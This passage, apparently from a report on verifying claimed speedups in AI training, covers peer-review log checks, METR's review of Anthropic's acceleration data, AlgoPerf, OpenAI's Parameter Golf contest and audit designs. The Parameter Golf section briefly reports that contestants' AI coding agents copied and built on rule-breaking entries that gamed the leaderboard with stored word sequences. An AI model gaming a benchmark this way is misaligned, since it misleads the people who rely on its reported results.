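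Many speedup claims depend on similar curves. If a team publishes the final loss of every run, readers can refit the baseline's curve and see how much the speedup changes. The Chinchilla error went undetected for two years, partly because the numbers were available only as coloured dots in a plot.

### Log checks in peer review

Conference reviewers could do some of these checks routinely. In September 2026, Hicsonmez and colleagues proposed that authors submit training logs with each paper and that reviewers check the paper's claims against them. The logs would include the number of weights, the amount of data, the learning rates and the loss over time. A reviewer could multiply the batch size by the number of steps to see whether the model had trained on more data than the paper stated.

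In a second check, authors would also submit the model's outputs and the program that scores them. A reviewer would run the program, confirm that nobody had removed difficult test cases, and compare the scores with those in the paper. Each paper would receive a public label, such as "consistent", "inconclusive" or "inconsistent".

To estimate the workload, the team asked five experienced reviewers to follow the instructions for two scoring programs. The shorter one took about 5 minutes on average, and the longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. Either adds little to the work of reviewing a paper. But the test measured only how long the checks took. Planting errors in some of the files would also have shown how many the reviewers could find.

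Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that these checks could miss forged result files, and that logs can't fully rule out leaked test data or a program that looks up the right answers. Another weakness for training improvements is that the proposal makes logs of ablation experiments optional, although these are often the main evidence that a particular change caused the gain. Reviewers would also need the logs from tuning the baseline to judge whether the comparison was fair.

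The team chose these lighter checks partly because it thinks mandatory code sharing is unrealistic. It used a language model to search the papers accepted at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that code sharing fell in 2025. The proportion of papers with public training code fell from 47% to 36% in a year at NeurIPS, and from 46% to 35% at ICCV, which is held every two years. At ICML it fell by only about one percentage point. The declines are smaller when papers that share only their test code are counted too, with almost no change at ICLR and a slight rise at ICML.

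Some of the measured decline may not be real. At NeurIPS, the proportion of suspected code links that the team could not download rose from 25% to 41%. The team notes that the language model sometimes picked links that did not lead to a paper's own code, so a failed download doesn't always mean missing code. Some code for the newest papers may also not have been released yet. For anyone trying to check a training improvement, though, the share of papers with training code matters more than its trend, and in 2025 that share was below half at each of the five conferences.

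### METR's review of Anthropic's internal data

A company can also show its records in confidence to an outside reviewer, who then publishes the conclusions. METR reviewed Anthropic's records this way from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It examined internal data on training, compute and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff, but did not rerun any training.

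According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this very uncertain and thought the true speedup could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

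This claim is about a company's overall pace, so it doesn't show whether any particular training change works. But it depends on a baseline, much as a speedup does. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Access to internal records did not settle this. METR also gave little weight to polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, because they had answered with little thought and an individual's speed doesn't measure the company's.

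The review cost much less than a large training run. Bot Mutiny puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. If each person costs $300,000 a year, 11 weeks of that work cost about $160,000, or 0.02% of a $1 billion run.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements, but only because it had access to confidential records. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on public and private versions of a report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded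 that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Readers have a similar problem checking METR's own findings, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision but agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

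METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Without the underlying numbers, outsiders can't test other interpretations the way Besiroglu and colleagues could with the Chinchilla data.

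## Reruns by a trusted third party

In a third-party rerun, one organisation with its own compute trains every claimant's method under rules it fixed in advance, and publishes the results. Each check takes as much compute as before, but nobody else has to repeat it. If 20 laboratories each ran their own $6,500 comparison to confirm the small claim priced earlier, they would spend $130,000 in total. Sharing one comparison that they all trusted would cost them $325 each. Claims tested together can also share a baseline, which reduces the compute per claim from 2.25C towards C.

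### How AlgoPerf works

The best-developed example is AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms run by the engineering consortium MLCommons. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) describes its design. Entrants submit code for an optimizer and its schedule. They can choose the batch size and how the program selects data, but they can't change the model or the loss function. The organisers run every submission on the same type of machine and measure how long it takes to reach a target score. This time includes any extra arithmetic the optimizer does at each step.

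The original benchmark has eight fixed tasks, called workloads: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing MRI scans, translating text, predicting the properties of molecules, and two each in image classification and speech recognition. The organisers add held-out workloads, variants of these tasks that have, for example, a different activation function. They draw the variants only after entrants can no longer change their code. An entry that fails on a variant loses its score on the matching fixed workload, so tuning a method narrowly to the known tasks is risky.

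Entrants choose between two tuning rules. Under external tuning, they supply a list or range of settings, and the organisers try several on each workload and count the fastest. Under self-tuning, the method must choose its own settings within a longer time limit, and any search it does counts as training time. Under both rules, the organisers repeat the procedure with five seeds and take the median time, so a method that reaches the target with only two of the five seeds gets no score for that workload.

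To combine the workloads, the organisers divide each entry's time by the fastest entry's time. Let ρ(τ) be the fraction of workloads on which this ratio is at most τ. The benchmark score is the average of ρ between τ = 1 and τ = 4:

B = (1/3) ∫₁⁴ ρ(τ) dτ

Suppose an entry is fastest on four of eight workloads, takes twice as long as the fastest entry on two, and misses the target on two. Then ρ is 0.5 up to τ = 2 and 0.75 from there to 4, so the score is (0.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 2)/3, or 0.67. An entry that took 1.5 times as long as the fastest on all eight would score higher, at 0.83.

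Setting the targets also took a large search. For each workload, Dahl and colleagues tried 200 settings for each of four standard optimizers, then trained the best configuration 20 more times and used its median result. The eight workloads required 6,560 runs, or about 71,000 hours on the benchmark's machines at the original time limits, not counting the held-out variants. An individual checker would need a similar search to get a strong baseline, but here one search served every entrant.

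### The first competition

MLCommons received 18 entries from 10 teams for the first competition and could score 15 of them. It had planned to use compute donated by Google for the top entries and for some promising ones from teams with limited resources. It later dropped the requirement that entrants report their own results, and the organisers computed all the results themselves.

According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), the organisers used 3,850 runs to test 11 externally tuned methods, with five settings and five repetitions on each of 14 workloads. They used another 420 runs to test six self-tuning methods. Each group included a baseline. Together, the runs took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight V100 chips. Such a machine has about the same peak speed as one H100, so at $3 per H100-hour the runs would cost roughly $150,000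 today, or about $10,000 for an average externally tuned method. The original design would have cost far more because it called for 20 settings instead of five.

Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer from a team at Meta, won under external tuning. It needed 28% less time on average than a tuned NAdamW baseline, a speedup of 1.39x. It did well on nearly all of the eight workloads, though it was the fastest entry on only two and took more than twice as long as the fastest on translation. On one of the image workloads, neither it nor the baseline reliably reached the target, and the organisers counted both as finishing at the time limit. Without that artificial tie, the saving is about 32%.

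Schedule-Free AdamW won under self-tuning and was the only self-tuning entry to beat its baseline, taking 8% less time (a speedup of 1.08). It averages the weights during training instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, so the user doesn't have to decide the length of the run in advance.

These results are stronger evidence than a developer's own comparison because the organisers chose the tasks and did the training. They apply to each team's submission as a whole, including its settings. They provide little evidence about pretraining language models, since none of the eight workloads was a language-modelling task and the longest time limit under external tuning was under 22 hours.

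Much of the work was engineering. Entrants could use either of two software frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, which differ in details such as how they choose starting weights. Without careful optimisation, the same workload could run up to 60% slower in one framework than in the other, a larger difference than the winner's gain. Kasimbeg and colleagues reduced most of these gaps to within 12%. Some rankings still changed after the results came out. The externally tuned version of Schedule-Free AdamW ranked seventh among the entries in MLCommons' announcement but second in the later analysis.

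The organisers had ties to some of the entrants. Kasimbeg, who led the scoring, belonged to the Google team behind three entries, and a member of the winning Meta team helped write the analysis. MLCommons restricted who could win prize money, and it awarded only $25,000 of the $50,000 available because the self-tuning results did not meet its conditions on affiliation. It also published the code and training logs, so sceptics can look for errors or favouritism without paying to repeat the runs.

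### A cheaper leaderboard in 2026

After the competition, Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping the held-out workloads, shortening the time limits and cutting the repetitions from five to three. Dropping the held-out workloads would hardly have changed the ranking, but scoring the entries on only three workloads could have changed it substantially. The 2026 leaderboard in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* follows these recommendations and adds a language-model workload. The table compares the rules for self-tuning entries.

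| | 2023 design | First competition | 2026 leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and held-out workloads | 8 + 8 | 8 + 6 | 9 + 0 |
| Repetitions | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Time limit, relative to external tuning | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Runs per entry | 80 | 70 | 27 |
| Machine | 8 V100s | 8 V100s | 4 A100s |
| Most training time per entry | 3,480 hours | 2,280 hours | 330 hours |

The two machines have similar peak speeds, so the maximum compute per entry fell by a factor of six or seven. By the same rough conversion to H100s, scoring all 13 entries would cost at most about $16,000. Google again paid for the compute.

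An updated version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first, but it reached only six of the nine targets. A JAX version of the same method came fifth and reached a different set of targets. The second-placed entry was called AdEMAMix, but its settings phased in that optimizer's long-running average of past updates over 500,000 steps. The workloads last between about 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so in practice the entry was a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry that used the long-running average came twelfth. A developer who read only the ranking would have wrongly credited AdEMAMix for the second-place result, and rerunning that entry's code would have given the same misleading result.

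The rules also affect which method looks best. Making every target 10% easier would have moved the genuine AdEMAMix entry from twelfth place to second. In a separate experiment, the organisers tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers on all nine workloads. They scored each setting by dividing the time limit by the time it took to reach the target, a time they sometimes extrapolated. Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51 with the best settings for each workload, but 0.93 and 0.99 with one setting for all nine. The self-tuning ranking, in which Muon's better entry came sixth, is therefore a poor guide for a laboratory that will tune its optimizer for one very large run. The experiment's 3,600 runs would take up to 29,500 hours, nearly seven times the limit for scoring the whole leaderboard.

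### Parameter Golf and the ten-minute limit

A contest can make claims easier to recheck by limiting the compute used for each training run. In OpenAI's 2026 contest Parameter Golf, contestants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train the best language model they could. The weights and code together had to fit in 16 megabytes, and a new record had to improve the loss by at least 0.005, according to Mintlify (2026), a copy of the contest's documentation.

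One such run takes 1.33 chip-hours and costs $4. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports over 2,000 submissions from more than 1,000 people in eight weeks. Running each once would cost about $8,000, under 1% of the $1 million in compute the cloud provider Runpod donated for the contest. OpenAI reproduced every entry on its main leaderboard and checked that each had been a record when submitted.

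The bottleneck was deciding which entries followed the rules. Most contestants used AI coding agents, and on some days hundreds of submissions arrived, too many for staff to read, so OpenAI built a bot to flag submissions for human review. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. *Unofficial* (2026), a contestant's dashboard, shows that before filtering, about 33 entries that relied on stored word sequences dominated the top places with scores below 0.5 bits per byte (lower is better), while the best entries within the rules scored between 1.05 and 1.12. The organisers had closed many of the 33. Rerunning such an entry would reproduce its score exactly, so a reviewer has to read the code to reject it.

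Software can do part of that reading. *InfraRSI* (2026), which uses AI agents to speed up training software, applied 16 fixed checks to 1,212 stored runs and rejected 400 of them. One check confirms that the candidate took the same number of optimizer steps as the reference. But fixed rules can have gaps. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* describes a contest that scored entries with a formula for compute use. The formula did not count copying and sorting data at first, and the organisers had to change it partway through.

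The limits that let Parameter Golf entries be checked with little compute also exclude most of the claims in dispute. At the speed assumed earlier, ten minutes on eight H100s is about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the small run and 1/260,000,000 of the large one. A contest at this scale can't detect a gain that appears late in a long run or only in a large model. The size limit also rewards methods that matter less elsewhere. Several of the entries OpenAI highlighted used better ways to compress the finished weights, which helps a model fit in 16 megabytes but doesn't make training more efficient. AI4AI-Bench allows longer runs, rerunning agents' training code for up to twelve hours on one chip, but its compute limit also excludes large models.

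### Agents can do the work but still need the chips

AI agents could take over much of the work in a third-party rerun, such as repairing old code, launching runs and comparing results. In a challenge linked to ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, participants used agents to try to reproduce claims from the conference's papers. A claim earned two points for a full reproduction or a full refutation, and one point for a reproduction at "toy" scale. Awarding full refutations the same points as full reproductions was sensible, since researchers otherwise have little reason to publish refutations.

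Participants had to run the real experiment at its actual scale whenever that was feasible. They could use a smaller stand-in only if the real setup was unavailable or infeasible, and they had to label it and explain why they couldn't run the original. The organisers offered chip credits in 750 slots, all of which were taken. So even with agents doing the work, the organisers had to ration compute and accept weaker evidence when there wasn't enough.

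The scoring also encouraged small tests. A full comparison for the small claim costs $6,500, while a ladder of smaller models costs $93. An agent that could choose either would earn two points by spending $6,500 on one full comparison, or about 70 points by spending it on ladders for 70 different claims. A general reward for reproductions will mostly produce cheap ones, so a third party that wants full-scale results has to pay for them specifically.

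When agents check one another's work, failed reproductions may also go unreported. In *Agora* (2026), agents shared code and results while developing small language models, and several reproduced the winning result on different hardware to within about 0.001 bits per byte. But the system did not record reproductions that agents attempted and never posted. If agents are more likely to post successes, the record will make a result look more reliable than it is. A third party can avoid this by registering each rerun before it starts.

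### Who could rerun a frontier claim

At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one comparison for a claimed speedup of 1.25 would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 11 months, with no repeat runs or tuning. Few organisations could provide that much compute. The largest AI developers compete with the claimant, and the largest cloud companies either sell computing time to the claimant or develop rival models. A government could stay neutral between companies, though perhaps not between its own and foreign ones. It would also probably have to rent the chips from one of these same firms.

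The comparison costs (1 + s)C. If the claim is true, each later run of the same size saves (s − 1)C compared with using the baseline, so the number of later runs needed to recover the cost is

(1 + s) / (s − 1)

The check breaks even at 9 planned runs for a speedup of 1.25, 21 for 1.1 and 3 for 2. If only half of the tested claims are true, each number doubles. A single developer planning two runs would lose money on the check, but an industry planning 20 might gain from sharing it. However, a company that refuses to contribute can still read a public result, so every company has a reason to let others pay. Contributors could keep the result to themselves, but then others could not use it. Cost is already a problem for much smaller efforts. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the organisers run every entry on rented machines,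 and describes the cost as high. The organisers have released their testing platform so that entrants can find faults on their own servers first.

Secrecy is the other difficulty, since a laboratory is unlikely to send its best recipe and its training data to an outsider's cluster. It could instead do the rerun on its own cluster under outside supervision:

1. The laboratory and the supervisor agree on the baseline, the amount of tuning for each method and the length of the runs.
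2. The laboratory commits to its code and data by publishing their hashes, and a public random draw fixes the seeds.
3. The laboratory trains both models while the supervisor watches the logs and collects hashes of the checkpoints.
4. The supervisor picks random segments for re-execution on isolated machines.
5. The supervisor measures both models on text that it has kept secret until then, and publishes the speedup but not the recipe.

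For the large claim, this takes the same 2.25C as any other comparison, plus about 0.1C to re-execute segments, for a total of about $2.4 billion. The laboratory also can't use the cluster for anything else in the meantime.

Some of the supervision could be automated. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, certify a run by recording fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training and occasionally requiring a replay. Their method can also be used to check whether the training data included a particular text, which would help a supervisor rule out leaks of the test material. They report little overhead for models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The model in the large claim is about a thousand times larger than the largest of these, so the method would need testing at much greater scale. Liu and Sharma also propose a public leaderboard of certified runs, which would let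 later claimants reuse a trusted baseline instead of training their own.

Under this arrangement the supervisor controls the comparison, the seeds, the test text and the published verdict, but not the chips or the engineers. A team that wants its new method to win might spend weeks fixing slow code for that method and leave similar faults in the baseline, without breaking any rule. One safeguard is to include tests with known answers. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark for agents that optimise training software, tests its own checks with an implementation known to be good and with deliberate faults, such as a wrong learning rate. A supervisor could likewise have the laboratory's team measure a change whose effect the supervisor already knows. The supervisor also needs payment that doesn't depend on the verdict, and the right to publish an unfavourable one. METR's review of Anthropic shows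 how much evidence a company can keep from outsiders when it has the right to redact.

### Checking a random fraction of claims

When there are too many claims to rerun, a third party can check a random sample. If 100 claimants each report a speedup of 1.25 at the scale of the small run, checking ten would cost $65,000, compared with $650,000 for all of them. If four of the ten fail, the best estimate is that 40 of the 100 would fail, although with so few checks the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%. The third party has to make the draw after the claims are public, and every claimant has to keep the code, data and logs ready. MLPerf, another MLCommons benchmark, already has rules on logging and on supplying source code for replication.

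Random checks also discourage deliberate exaggeration, but only if the penalty is large. Let p be the chance of a check, G what a claimant gains from a false claim that nobody checks, and F the penalty for failing. A claimant expects to lose by cheating if F is greater than G(1 − p)/p. At p = 0.1, the penalty has to exceed nine times the gain. Severe penalties would fall on honest people too, because a test with 80% power fails one true claim in five. A third party should therefore repeat a failed check before it punishes anyone. The threat of a penalty has no effect on people who believe their mistaken claims, and checking ten claims in 100 leaves 90 untested.

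Organisers with limited resources often choose which results to verify. ARC Prize runs the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which ranks AI systems on reasoning puzzles. It verifies results on some of the test sets and leaves the rest self-reported except in extraordinary cases. Checking the most striking results makes sense if those are the ones people will act on, but their failure rate doesn't show how reliable the unchecked results are.

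### Testing several changes in one run

A third party can also test several claims together. Suppose eight teams each claim a speedup of 1.05 from changes that a developer could use together. If the gains multiply, the combined speedup should be 1.05^8, or about 1.48. One run with all eight changes and one baseline run together take 2.48C. Testing the changes separately against a shared baseline would take about 9C.

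Suppose the combined speedup is only 1.28. The third party trains a model with four of the changes and finds a speedup of 1.22, as expected, so the problem lies in the other four. It tests two of those and gets the expected 1.10, then tests one of the last pair and finds that it slows training, with a speedup of 0.91. These three runs bring the total to about 5.5C, still well below 9C. This calculation assumes that the baseline's loss curve is accurate enough to convert each loss into a speedup, and that chance variation is small compared with 5%.

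The saving disappears if many of the changes are faulty, because the third party will have to test most of them separately. The search can also mislead if the changes interact, as they did in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' experiments, so a lower total than expected doesn't prove that any one claim was false. A total that meets expectations can still include a harmful change if another change did unusually well. That may not matter to a developer who plans to use the whole bundle, but the result doesn't show which teams were right.

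### Using the next production run as the test

For the largest claims, the only affordable full-scale run may be one that a laboratory already plans to do. Suppose a laboratory plans a $1 billion run and, from smaller runs of its old recipe, predicts a final loss of 2.000. It then adopts the new optimizer and finishes at 1.978. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, that difference corresponds to a speedup of 1.25. The test adds almost nothing to the laboratory's compute bill. A third party can make the test more credible by holding a dated copy of the prediction and measuring the final loss itself.

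The weakness is that no matched baseline exists. If the prediction is off by up to 0.01 in either direction, the speedup could be anywhere from 1.13 to 1.38. Changes to the data and code since the last large model could also explain a better result. The test also puts the product at risk. If the new optimizer needed 10% more compute than the old one to reach the same loss, the laboratory would have wasted about $90 million of its $1 billion.

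A matched pair of runs using a tenth of the production run's compute, with the same data and code, would cost about $230 million and reduce all three problems. The pair would measure the speedup directly at that size, separate the optimizer's effect from those of the other changes, and let the laboratory drop the optimizer before the main run. The speedup at full size would still be a prediction, since the laboratory would train only one model at that size.
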